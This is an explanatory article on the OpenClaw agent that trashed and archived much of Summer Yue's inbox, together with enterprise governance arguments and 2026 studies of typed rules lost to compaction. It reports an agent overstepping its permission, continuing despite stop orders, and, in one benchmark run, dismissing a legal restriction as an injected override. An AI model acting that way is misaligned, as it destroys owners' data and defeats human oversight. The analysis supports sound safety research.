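# What the OpenClaw inbox deletion teaches about governing AI agents in companies

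## What happened to the inbox?

In February 2026 an AI agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, who had told it to make suggestions and wait for her approval. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She typed several messages telling the agent to stop, but it carried on until she reached the computer it was running on and shut the software down. Her post about the incident on the social network X had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

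Writers on business software soon cited the case in arguments about how companies should control agents. Those arguments depend on what went wrong, which is still partly uncertain.

### OpenClaw

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools, such as an email client or a command line. The model itself only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, feeds it text, runs the actions specified in its output and manages its memory.

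Yue's harness was OpenClaw, a free, open-source program. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it in November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and renamed it several times before settling on OpenClaw at the end of January. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, and the owner talks to it through a messaging app. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the project on his blog, counted 10,000 saved changes to its code from 600 contributors by mid-February, less than three months after the first. The owner can choose which model to run inside it. Yue did not name hers in the parts of her posts that the press quoted.

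People gave OpenClaw a great deal of access because it was designed to be used that way. Its website listed "Clears your inbox" first among its uses. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life, and that it takes the initiative where other assistants wait for commands. But Landymore reported in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that executives at Meta and other companies had banned employees from using OpenClaw on work machines.

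Yue was using her own installation of OpenClaw on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the inbox held personal email. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* describes it as professional correspondence but gives no source. The first account is better supported. If it is correct, the deletion was a private accident and applies to companies only by analogy.

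To do anything outside the conversation, the model has to make a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness carries out, such as "move these messages to the trash". One of OpenClaw's tools, exec, runs whatever command the model writes, as if a person had typed it into the computer's command line. For email, Yue's agent used exec to run gog, a small program that the newsletter Agent Dispatch describes as OpenClaw's built-in connection to Gmail and other Google services. The model writes a command that searches the inbox, the harness runs it and returns the results as text, and the model writes the next command. Nothing in Yue's setup made this loop pause for a person.

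### The run

Yue had tried the setup on what she called her "toy inbox", a small account whose contents mattered little to her. It worked there for weeks, and she came to trust it.

Then she moved on to her real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail in some other accounts when she added this one. She asked it over WhatsApp to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete", and added "don't action until I tell you to".

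Screenshots show what she saw next on her phone, and Willison (2026) transcribed part of their text on 23 February. They show the agent's commands, each labelled as an exec call. One searches the inbox and returns up to 20 messages. Another has the note "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for mail "already in my keep list".

At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what was going on and whether it could describe what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the note "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it" and another with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

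These notes were the model's comments on its own commands, which OpenClaw displayed in the chat. In Willison's transcription they start with a hash sign, which on a command line marks a comment, text that the computer skips and that programmers use to explain what a command is for. Some of the press coverage wrongly presents the notes as replies to Yue, and Landymore describes the agent as "blowing her off". Willison's transcription contains no answer to any of Yue's four messages, so it doesn't show whether the model had read them and gone on anyway or had not yet received them.

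Yue ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb" and, as she later wrote to the agent, "killed all the processes on the host", meaning she had the operating system end the programs. That worked, and it would have worked whatever text the model was processing, because the operating system can end a program without going through the model.

Her instruction to wait was a typed rule, a limit that exists only as text the model reads, whether in a chat message, a memory file or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a harness gives the model along with the conversation). A typed rule works if the model still has the text and acts on it. An enforced control is a limit that software outside the model applies, so it holds whatever the model remembers or decides. Yue would have had an enforced control if her email provider had refused deletion requests from the agent's login, or if a setting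 in the harness had held every trash command until she pressed a button. As far as anyone can tell from the screenshots, no enforced control protected her mail from the model.

### Yue's explanation

Yue wrote that the inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent "lost my original instruction" during the compaction.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. This includes the owner's messages, the model's commands and everything that comes back from those commands, including the contents of emails. Before a long session outgrows the window, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the session with a short summary, a process called compaction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes OpenClaw's documentation, which describes the result as "a compact summary entry".

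Compaction could remove a rule that protects an inbox. The owner types the rule once, before the work begins, and every search then adds another batch of messages to the session. By the time the window is nearly full, the rule is among the older material that compaction replaces with a summary. Suppose the summary is "the user wants old mail cleared from this account, and here is the keep list so far". That would be a reasonable description of the work, but it would omit the only clause that protected the mail. From then on, the model would have only the summary, because the original message would no longer be in its window.

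This account is plausible because it explains why the problem didn't appear in the toy inbox. A small inbox may never have filled the context window. If so, weeks of good results there were no evidence of how the agent would behave after a compaction. Yue said, "Got overconfident because this workflow had been working on my toy inbox for weeks."

The agent's notes also fit this explanation. They mention a keep list, which suggests that the agent still had the results of its sorting but had lost the condition attached to it. Yue was not the only user to have trouble with compaction. The Daily Star mentions others who had complained on GitHub, the site that hosts OpenClaw's code, about losing days of an agent's context without notice.

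Compaction can explain why the deletions started, but it does much less to explain why they continued after 6:01. Yue's orders to stop were new messages, so an earlier compaction could not have removed them. Explaining that part requires knowing how the harness handles incoming messages. According to Tom's Hardware, readers later told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop".

### Did the agent remember the rule?

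After the run, Yue reminded the agent that she had asked it not to act without her approval and asked, "do you remember that?" The agent replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." It then said it had trashed and archived the mail without first showing her a plan.

Taken literally, this contradicts her explanation. If the agent remembered the rule, compaction had not removed it, and the model broke a rule it had read. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* more or less adopts this reading, describing an agent that remembered the order and violated it anyway.

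The agent's reply doesn't show that the rule had stayed in its context window, because Yue's question restated the rule and so put it back there before the agent answered. The agent may also have been able to retrieve the rule from storage. According to VelvetShark's guide to OpenClaw's memory, the session transcript and an index for retrieving old material are separate from the context window, so text can drop out of the window and still exist elsewhere on the machine.

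More generally, a model asked why it did something composes its answer from whatever text it has at that point, so the answer should not be treated as a log. A model that had lost the rule and one that had ignored it could both give the same apologetic yes to an angry owner with a list of trashed messages.

According to The Daily Star, the agent ended its reply by saying that it had saved a rule to its memory to show Yue a plan and get her approval before acting, and that "It won't happen again". Tom's Hardware identifies the memory file as MEMORY.md and notes that its contents survive compaction. If Yue is right about the cause, this is a sensible fix. If the model still had her original instruction when it deleted the mail, the new rule fixes nothing, because it is also only text that the model can fail to follow.

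### Did Yue tell it to be proactive?

In a different account, Yue's other instructions were partly to blame. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* states that she had encouraged the agent to be proactive, and names Windows Central among the outlets that reported this.

Yet Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's own account, which suggests otherwise. When another X user guessed that instructions to be proactive had caused the deletions, Yue replied that before the incident she had deleted every such line she could find in "the md files", the plain-text files where OpenClaw keeps standing instructions. "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet", she added. CoClaw also gets the date of her post wrong, so there is little reason to prefer its version to hers.

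However, her answer leaves open the possibility that she missed a line about being proactive. That line would have been in a file, while her order to wait was in the chat, where compaction could drop it. If OpenClaw treats that file as it treats MEMORY.md, the line would have survived the compaction, and the agent would have continued with an instruction to take the initiative and no order to wait. Yue's explanation would still hold, but the leftover line would make it worse for her.

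The detail in Tom's Hardware about the other accounts suggests a similar explanation. If Yue had already allowed the agent to archive mail in those accounts, a loose summary could have extended that permission to the inbox she only wanted it to check. This is a guess, though her word "too" makes it a little more plausible.

### What the record leaves open

A complete session log could settle which of these accounts is right, but none is public. CoClaw points out that there is also no full transcript of the prompts and no post-mortem from OpenClaw's developers. The log would show whether compaction took place before the first deletion, whether the summary mentioned the rule, which files the model had loaded, and when Yue's messages reached it. Without it, the compaction account is a plausible diagnosis from the person best placed to make one, and she was still unsure about part of it.

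The amount of coverage can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Two public registers of AI incidents list the case, but neither investigated it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single press report about Yue's posts and says only that the agent "attempted to delete" her emails. The summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is labeled as AI-generated.

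Even the date of the run is slightly uncertain. Yue's posts are dated 23 February, when it was still Sunday the 22nd in parts of the United States, and those quoted in the press give no date for the run. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 23 February, the same date as the posts. The note about mail "older than Feb 15" suggests that the run took place after that day.

The sources also disagree on how much mail Yue lost. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports over 200 emails. IBTimes UK reports that thousands of messages vanished and, in the same article, that the inbox only "nearly" suffered total erasure. Gizmodo reports that the entire inbox was deleted. That is hard to reconcile with the screenshots, which show the agent sparing recent mail and a keep list, and still looking for old messages to remove while Yue was trying to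 stop it.

"Hundreds" is the safest description, but it comes from the agent's own apology and, like the rest of that message, may be wrong. Yue's posts, as the press quoted them, give no number.

The apology also refers to mail the agent had "bulk-trashed and archived". Neither is permanent deletion. An archived message leaves the inbox but stays in the account. The agent's commands were addressed to Gmail, where a trashed message stays in the Trash folder for 30 days. Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email* confirms that users can recover it themselves during that time. Yue posted well within the 30 days. She may have got everything back that evening, but she doesn't mention it in any of the posts that the press quoted.

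## What lessons did writers on enterprise AI draw from it?

Writers for a business audience mostly treated Yue's explanation as settled and moved on to what companies should do. Cobus Greyling made the fullest argument in *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion article that TechRadar published in April 2026. Greyling is chief evangelist at Kore.ai, which sells software for running and supervising AI agents, and much of the article's second half describes that software. The argument in the first half is worth considering regardless of who makes it.

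### Greyling's argument

Greyling uses "governance" for the limits on what an agent may see and do, together with whatever makes those limits hold. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A prompt can be forgotten. Yue's order to wait was in the older part of the session, and compaction removed it.
2. An agent pursuing a goal doesn't distinguish between suggesting a deletion and carrying it out. Unless something in the system forces it to pause before an irreversible step, it will not pause.
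3. A company may have thousands of employees using agents on sensitive data, so it can't depend on what each of them remembers to type.
4. Therefore the limits have to sit in the platform on which the agents run, and someone has to set them before any agent starts work.

Premise 1 goes a little beyond the evidence, because compaction is only Yue's own diagnosis. Researchers have tested how well typed rules hold, but Greyling relies on this one case. Still, his argument can hold even if that diagnosis is wrong. In a reader comment on the Krebs on Security article, Josh Devon argued that the agent disregarded its instructions rather than forgot them. He said an agent that finds deletion the most efficient way to its goal will treat the prompt as a suggestion. Devon and Greyling disagree about what went wrong but recommend the same kind of remedy. That is reasonable, since a control that holds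 every trash command would work whether the agent forgot its instructions or ignored them.

Premise 2 is too strong. Yue's agent had spent weeks on the toy inbox making suggestions and waiting, and by Greyling's own account it handled every scenario there as expected. So it could tell suggesting from doing while it still had the instruction. The argument needs only the weaker premise that once the instruction is gone, nothing else in a setup like Yue's treats a deletion differently from a search, since OpenClaw ran both as exec commands.

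Premise 3 makes this an argument about companies, where scale matters. Suppose an agent follows a typed rule in 999 runs out of 1,000. Someone who starts one run a day will see a failure about once in three years, and will probably call the setup reliable. A company where 5,000 people do the same will see about five failures a day. Nobody knows the real rate for a task like Yue's. But even if her real inbox had been no bigger than the toy one, her weeks of good results would be weak evidence that the setup is reliable enough for a company.

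The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises support the claim that the limits must sit outside the text the model reads, but a platform is only one place to put them. An email provider can refuse a request, a harness can hold a tool call, and neither has to come from a company like Kore.ai. The Cloud Security Alliance's *From Guardrails to Governance* states a more defensible version: "Conversational approval cannot serve as a substitute for operational authorization." In other words, a yes or no in a chat is not a permission that software checks.

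Greyling moves from that point to platforms by contrasting open-source and consumer tools, where the individual user is in control, with "enterprise-grade" ones. The contrast is weak, because a tool's price doesn't determine whether it enforces limits or leaves users to rely on prompts. Devon's comment promoted an open-source extension to OpenClaw that checks each tool call against a written policy and blocks the forbidden ones. Nvidia announced its own layer of enforced limits for OpenClaw in March, a month before Greyling's article came out.

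### The controls and the product

Greyling says governance should include firm limits built into the system itself, access "scoped to what each person needs", a confirmation step before any irreversible action, and a way to undo the damage afterwards. Later in the article, Greyling adds a continuous audit trail of what every agent does.

All five relate to Yue's case, although they would have helped to very different degrees. Yue thought she already had the confirmation control. Recoverability matters only after the mail has been deleted. An audit trail would not have saved any messages, but it could have settled what went wrong. Greyling states flatly that Yue had no audit trail, which is doubtful, because OpenClaw keeps a transcript of each session on the owner's machine. She lacked a record held by somebody else.

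As worded, the second item would still let an agent working for Yue delete her mail. It bases the agent's access on what each *person* needs, and Yue needed full access to her own mailbox. The principle of least privilege, which grants only the access a task needs, would have limited the agent to reading the mail, because it needed no more than that to suggest what to delete.

The article then turns to "our platform" and lists six groups of features. Several have no bearing on the deletion:

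- Masking personal data hides details such as names or account numbers from the agent. An agent can trash a message with the names masked as easily as any other.
- Single sign-on, which lets employees use one company login for many services, helps to establish who is connecting. Nobody doubted that Yue was the owner of the account.
- Restrictions on network addresses keep out strangers' computers, but the agent was on Yue's own Mac mini.
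- Data retention settings determine what the platform stores and for how long. At most they would have preserved evidence.

Role-based user management is of limited use here because Yue had legitimate access to her own mail. Workspace controls, which let an administrator decide the permissions and types of agent that employees may use, might have kept an agent like hers away from the account. The feature group that Greyling calls orchestration comes closest to what she lacked. It includes guardrails and fallback behaviour that an administrator configures, and one of those guardrails could be a rule that holds deletions, though Greyling doesn't say so. The two principles that fit the incident best are confirmation before an irreversible act and recovery, and neither is listed by name among the six groups.

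The list looks much more like a description of Kore.ai's existing products than a response to what happened to Yue. In the documentation for one of them, AI for Work, *Account and Workspace* describes a console where administrators manage workspaces, users, agents, security and audit logs, and *Security and Control* covers single sign-on, encryption and data retention.

The timing also suited Kore.ai. Its *Newsroom* page records the launch of its Agent Management Platform on 17 March 2026, about three weeks after Yue's posts, and lists Greyling's article among its media coverage on 15 April. *Kore.ai launches platform to tackle enterprise AI sprawl* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the product as a central place to govern and monitor agents, including those a company has built with other vendors' tools. Kore.ai's blog post *The AI governance gap* makes the same case as Greyling and puts most of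 the blame on the platforms that companies bought. Kore.ai has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a different platform.

None of this refutes the argument. Greyling's employer is on the byline, and plenty of other people reached a similar view. The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends isolation, least privilege and human approval for agents with risky combinations of access in *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*. In September Gourab Basu of the software company meshIQ told Zorz (2026), in *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*, that governance must be part of execution and not just prompts. But most of these people also sell something, which seems to affect their remedies more than their diagnoses. Greyling recommends an agent platform, and Devon recommends a tool-call filter and helped to publish it.

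### Where other writers disagree

Jannes Stubbemann disagrees most sharply with Greyling, in the essay *OpenClaw Deleted Her Inbox. The Problem Wasn't OpenClaw.* According to CoClaw's summary, Stubbemann argues that the real failure was that the system lost the operator's intent once the work was under way, not that it had an email tool. Yue had granted access on a condition, and the agent kept the access after the condition had disappeared.

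Greyling could accept that description, but it suggests a different fix. If the problem is lost intent, the harness should carry the instruction through every summary, so that the model still has "ask first" at the thousandth email. Greyling would instead stop relying on the instruction. Preserving it would probably have helped if Yue is right about compaction, but would have done nothing if the model still had the rule and broke it. However, a typed rule can express wishes that permissions can't. No email provider offers a setting for "delete the old newsletters but keep anything I might regret losing".

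Etay Maor, in SecurityWeek's *Why Agentic AI Systems Need Better Governance*, places the mistake earlier, when people give the agent its authority. OpenClaw acts with the same access rights as its user, so a single chat message can lead to a deleted file, a message to an outsider or a change to a company's servers. *Agentic AI Evolution and the Security Claw*, published by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, makes the same point, describing the agent as "acting as you" inside systems that nobody designed for autonomous behaviour. On this view, compaction only triggered the accident, which was possible because the agent's login let it do anything to the mail that Yue could.

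This is a good diagnosis, but Maor's remedies don't match it. Maor advises companies to find out who is using agents, try the agents in a limited deployment first, and watch the network for traffic to attackers. Yue ran a limited deployment, and it went well for weeks. Her agent's traffic consisted of ordinary requests to Gmail from a program she had authorised, so it contained nothing for a network monitor to flag. Maor is vice president of threat intelligence at Cato Networks, a network security company, and most of the article is about attacks through malicious extensions, fake installers and prompt injection (planting text in an email or web page so that the model treats it as an instruction).

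Brian Krebs, the journalist behind Krebs on Security, also moves from the inbox deletion to a different risk, and does so more openly. He allows readers "a little schadenfreude" over Yue, then writes that the risk to organisations "is no laughing matter". Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, had found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet. Anyone who reached a badly configured one could read every credential its agent used. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs that far too many people run OpenClaw without isolating it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from the real one.

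Isolating the agent would not have helped Yue, though it is good advice against intruders. An agent on a virtual machine with a working Gmail login can empty an inbox as easily as one on a Mac mini. Greyling also blurs the distinction between accidents and attacks by bringing in Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally that lets an attacker steal information. There is no sign that anyone attacked Yue or that any of her emails contained planted instructions. Her case is evidence about accidents, so it does not justify spending on intrusion detection.

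Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, was more concerned with who is responsible for the damage. According to Ahmed, Crawford told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that technology companies had spent a decade on "accountability laundering", blaming an algorithm for their own actions. Crawford wants rigorous testing before people delegate to agents, and an audit that can trace a failure end to end and show who was responsible. Greyling also lists "who is accountable when it gets it wrong" among the questions a company should ask early, but doesn't answer it.

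Accountability laundering doesn't describe Yue's case well, because she called it a "rookie mistake" and blamed her own overconfidence, and no company had deployed the agent on her behalf. It fits better when an employer runs the agent and a customer loses something. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University's law school, examines the legal side in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026). In the traditional law of agency, a principal gives someone a goal and a scope of authority, and that person's actions within the scope bind the principal. Ma thinks OpenClaw matches this closely but sees a large gap, because nobody can sue the software and its duty of loyalty is "ultimately a system prompt". So if an employer's agent deletes a client's records, the client has to seek redress from the people and companies involved. Crawford's audit would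 help establish which of them is responsible, but it would not prevent the deletion.

Some writers would keep such agents away from anything important. TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready* dismisses Yue's instruction as a "linguistic child's lock". Corporate Board Member's *OpenClaw* tells chief executives and boards to prohibit OpenClaw and similar agents on systems with access to live data, and to allow experiments only on separate hardware. This ban would have saved the inbox and is the cheapest option for a company with no pressing use for agents.

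A ban may be no more than a typed rule for employees. Gupta (2026), in *Govern AI by design, not by prohibition*, argues that bans seldom work because staff have real reasons to use AI and will look for ways around them. He cites research reported by Reuters in which 31% of UK respondents said they used generative AI without their employer's knowledge. That figure covers chatbots as well as agents, and Gupta's employer, In2IT Technologies, is another company with an interest in selling the alternative to a ban. But Maor gives a similar figure for agents alone, saying that 29% of employees use unsanctioned ones. If either figure is roughly right, a board that bans agents also needs software that blocks them.

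### From one person's inbox to a company

All of these lessons are open to the objection that this was one person's experiment, apparently on her own mail, and companies don't work like that. OpenClaw's documentation describes the program, by default, as a personal assistant that serves one trusted operator and runs commands without asking for approval. Greyling more or less concedes the point by writing that Yue used a tool "never designed to carry the weight of governance". If the objection is right, the case shows that a personal tool lacks a company's controls, which hardly anyone doubted.

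The objection is partly right. If the same agent had been working on an employee's mailbox at a well-run company, an administrator could have cut off the account's access remotely, and nobody would have had to run to a Mac mini to stop the agent. The company would probably have had logs from the email service, and it might have had backups. ET Newsroom's *The Speed Is the Story*, from the IT department of the University of Texas at Austin, points out that organisations already grant people access by role, audit what they do and revoke access when they leave, and could extend all of this to agents. The Cloud Security Alliance goes further and claims that in traditional company systems no application takes a privileged action without passing through layers of policy, access checks and logging.

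But those layers check which account is making a request and whether it has permission. An agent using an employee's login passes both tests, and an employee needs no special privileges to delete her own old mail. The log would show the employee trashing hundreds of messages on a Sunday evening. So the administrators and backups that companies already have would mostly have helped to stop the run and repair the damage. They would not have kept the first message out of the trash unless somebody had given the agent a narrower login than its user's. This is presumably why Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, treats the matter as one of privileged access, the security term for accounts with unusually wide powers.

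A company whose agents share credentials is in a worse position than Yue, who had only one agent and knew it was deleting her mail. When several agents use the same login, the company can't tell from the log which one acted, and revoking the login to stop one agent also stops the others. According to a VentureBeat headline on the news aggregator Feedbagel, most enterprises still let agents share credentials.

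If the size of Yue's real inbox triggered the trouble, any job with enough material could do the same, and companies have far more material than she did. In a Kore.ai survey that Business Wire carried in June 2026, 41% of agents were running data migrations and system updates, work that can fill a context window. Crawford, Maor and Kore.ai, whose new platform includes a studio for testing agents before deployment, all put some faith in trials. But a company that runs its pilot on a small sample of its records will learn little about how an agent behaves in long sessions, as happened with Yue's toy inbox.

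Yue's job title is weaker evidence that ordinary users will struggle with agents than many writers assume. Ahmed asks what hope there is for everyone else if a director at Meta's superintelligence lab has trouble with them. But an expert in how models behave may not be an expert in administering email accounts, and enthusiasts are more likely than most people to connect an experimental agent to their mail. Still, Yue had tried the setup for weeks and searched its standing instructions for lines that told the agent to be proactive, and few sales managers would do either. A company that relies on each user to take such precautions will get fewer of them than Yue took, and hers did not prevent the deletion.

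A company's losses can also spread in a way that Yue's could not. Trashing an old email affects nothing else, but deleting a customer's record may stop an invoice or cancel a delivery, and another agent may then act on the missing data. In the same Kore.ai survey, 40% of enterprises had seen a single agent failure cascade across several systems. Kore.ai sells a solution to this problem, so the true share could be a good deal lower, but the mechanism is real. Companies can therefore take less comfort from their backups, because restoring a record does not undo what its deletion set off.

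## How well do typed rules hold?

Greyling's only evidence that an agent can lose its instructions was Yue's case. Later in 2026, several research groups tested how often and why typed rules fail.

A rule can drop out of the text the model receives, which is what Yue thinks happened. The model can also receive the rule and break it, as Josh Devon argued in his comment on the Krebs on Security article. Software can easily put a missing rule back. Stopping a model from breaking a rule it has received takes more than a reminder.

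Newer models have since replaced most of those tested in these experiments. This is not a major drawback for judging Yue's case, because many of the tested models are close to what she could have been running in February.

### Rules that compaction removes

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how compaction affects rules. Each test session opens with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After a long stretch of ordinary work, the user asks for something the rule forbids. The agent responds with one tool call, and a program checks whether that call breaks the rule, for example by looking at the recipient's address. Chen tested the same request with both the full session and a compacted version in the model's context. The difference between the two violation rates shows how much compaction weakens the rule.

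The main experiment covered nine tasks, seven models and 1,323 episodes across several conditions. With the full session in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each did so in 59%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none. Each model's figure comes from only 27 episodes, so the ranking is rough.

Chen then tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. A separate language model read the compacted sessions from five of the models and judged whether each still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0% over the 90 episodes where the rule had survived and 38% over the 315 where the summary had dropped it. With one summary that omitted the rule, GLM-5.1 had a violation rate of 60%. When Chen added the rule back to that summary, the rate fell to zero. GLM-5.1 also followed the rule in an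 uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens (the word fragments that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word), so length alone did not explain its violations.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 violated rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that picks a reliable model for its agent may gain little if a less reliable one writes the summaries. The violation rate was also higher when summaries were shorter or repeated, and it reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. An inbox as big as Yue's could well have caused more than one round.

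The effect of compaction also depended on the kind of rule. Five of the nine rules were what Chen calls soft policies, such as no purchases above $100 or no email in languages other than English. These forbid something ordinary and helpful for reasons particular to the organisation, and compaction raised violations of them by 50 percentage points on average. The other four were hard safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number, and compaction raised violations of these by only 6 points. Models tend to refuse requests to break these norms even without a rule, because they were trained to.

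Chen did not test an "ask before acting" rule. The closest rules were the spending limit, where violations rose by 43 points, and a ban on deleting tables in a live company database, where they rose by 14. Yue's rule looks more like the spending limit, because clearing old newsletters out of an inbox is a normal request and nothing in a model's training would prevent it once her instruction was gone.

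Even so, the 30% can't be applied to Yue's case. In Chen's sessions the user explicitly asks for the forbidden act, whereas Yue never asked for a deletion. Her summary would have had to lose the order to wait and also change "suggest what you would archive or delete" into an instruction to archive and delete. Chen also used aggressive compaction, with a tight limit on the length of the summary. These differences suggest that a single compaction would be less dangerous in a setup like Yue's, but several compactions were likely, which would raise the risk.

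### Where the owner types the rule

Chen next delivered the same soft policies to three models through different channels. Compaction did not weaken a rule in the system message, or system prompt. Violations were 50 points higher when the same rule was in a user's message, 45 points higher when it was in the agent's memory, and 33 points higher when it was in text returned by a tool. This is because a harness typically leaves the system message alone and compacts everything else.

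Yue typed her rule into WhatsApp, so it reached the agent as a user's message, the worst of the four places.

The poor figure for memory may not apply to the new rule that the agent said it had saved to MEMORY.md. Chen's memory entries were part of the session that the harness compacted. If Tom's Hardware is right that the contents of MEMORY.md survive compaction, OpenClaw's memory file behaves more like Chen's system message.

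The compaction method also mattered. Cutting off the oldest text led to violations in 38% of episodes, and a written summary led to violations in 26%. A method that keeps the session's oldest turn along with the newest ones led to none, because the rule was in the oldest turn. This method would have been little help to Yue if her agent was already archiving mail in other accounts when she added the real inbox, because her rule would then have been somewhere in the middle of the session.

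Chen saw the same failure in widely used toolkits for building agents. With LangGraph's summarising memory, DeepSeek's violation rate went from 0% to 65% over 20 runs. With a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages, the rate reached 100%. Chen did not test OpenClaw, but the mechanism is not specific to the toolkits tested.

### Rules that fade without compaction

An agent can stop following a rule that is still in its context window. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in a scripted session of debugging a web application. At the second turn, the agent read a policy file with eight rules about the form of its answers. Three required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five forbade something, such as bullet points. Several turns later, the user asked for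 a detailed report, and a program checked the report against all eight rules.

Mistral Large 3 kept the ban on bullet points in 73% of sessions when the request came at turn 5, in 33% at turn 16 and in 20% at turn 25, but it included the incident number every time. The sessions peaked at around 35,000 tokens, far below these models' context limits, so the policy file was still in context.

Gamage's explanation is that when a model obeys a requirement, it leaves an example in the session that it later copies, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves nothing to copy. If this is right, a prohibition like Yue's is less likely to hold than a requirement, and it may help to reword such rules as requirements, for example "end every batch with a list of proposed deletions and a question".

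The finding is narrower than the title suggests, though. Only two of the five prohibitions faded badly in Mistral's sessions, the one on bullet points and the one on code blocks, which held in 53% of sessions at turn 25. The other three still held in at least 87%. A model would naturally use bullet points and code blocks in a technical report, so those two rules may have faded because they conflicted with the task. Fading isn't inevitable, since Google's Gemma 4 31B broke the ban on bullet points only twice in 363 trials. These rules also concern formatting, and Gamage says the decay of rules with real consequences is untested.

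Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions every few turns, before their effect fades, and states that this restores compliance. The idea is sensible, but none of the experiment's three arms tested it.

### Rules that the model has and breaks

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to Yue's setup. It had agents carry out 44 office tasks in working imitations of Gmail, three other Google services and Slack. In 24 of the tasks, the agent had to avoid some harm, such as deleting protected emails or forwarding confidential figures. A program compared the accounts before and after each run, so the score depended on what the agent did rather than what it wrote.

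Li and colleagues put ten written rules in the agents' system context, where Chen found rules to be safest. Five of the rules concerned safety, including one that told the agent to verify before destructive actions, delete only what clearly matched the task, and preserve "anything ambiguous, starred, financial, or work-related". With these rules and files explaining how to use each service, agents on OpenClaw still did something harmful in many runs on safety tasks, from 7% with GPT-5.4 to 23% with Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

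To see what the rules themselves changed, one has to compare runs with and without them while keeping the explanatory files in place. (With neither, the agents on OpenClaw hardly managed to do anything, good or bad.) Li and colleagues ran that comparison for six pairings of a harness and a model:

| Harness and model | Harmful runs, no rules | Harmful runs, with rules | Safely completed, no rules | Safely completed, with rules |
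|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 10% | 45% | 48% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5 | 29% | 23% | 41% | 48% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 13% | 33% | 48% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18% | 23% | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48% | 33% | 20% | 23% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 13% | 34% | 50% |

The rules helped more often than not. Harm fell in four of the six pairings and rose in two, while the share of tasks the agent completed safely rose in all six. The increases in harm may be due to chance, because the margins of error are wide. They may also come from the other five rules on the page, which told agents to be thorough. An agent that works through every email instead of the first few has more opportunities to delete the wrong one.

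Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to tempt agents into mistakes, so agents should make fewer in ordinary office work. But the researchers wrote the rules after studying how agents had failed in a pilot on largely the same tasks. A company that writes its rules before seeing how agents fail at its work will probably do worse.

One task had a rule much like Yue's. A legal review among the documents prohibited amending any contracts until the clients had been notified. GLM-5 on OpenClaw amended them anyway in 67% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OpenClaw never did, and every other pairing of model and harness did so in 15% to 56%. In one run on the Claude Code harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about the legal obstacle, but then classified it as one of the "embedded override" instructions it had to ignore under its first safety rule. Following that typed rule, which was meant to protect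 the user, it changed all five contracts.

#### Wording

Better wording might help when models break rules that they have. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in November in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*. AGENTS.md is a plain-text file of standing instructions that an agent loads at the start of each session. Many software projects have one for coding agents, and OpenClaw uses one too. Tsuchida and colleagues added one rule to the files of 86 programming tasks, telling the agent to put a particular comment under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every function had the comment.

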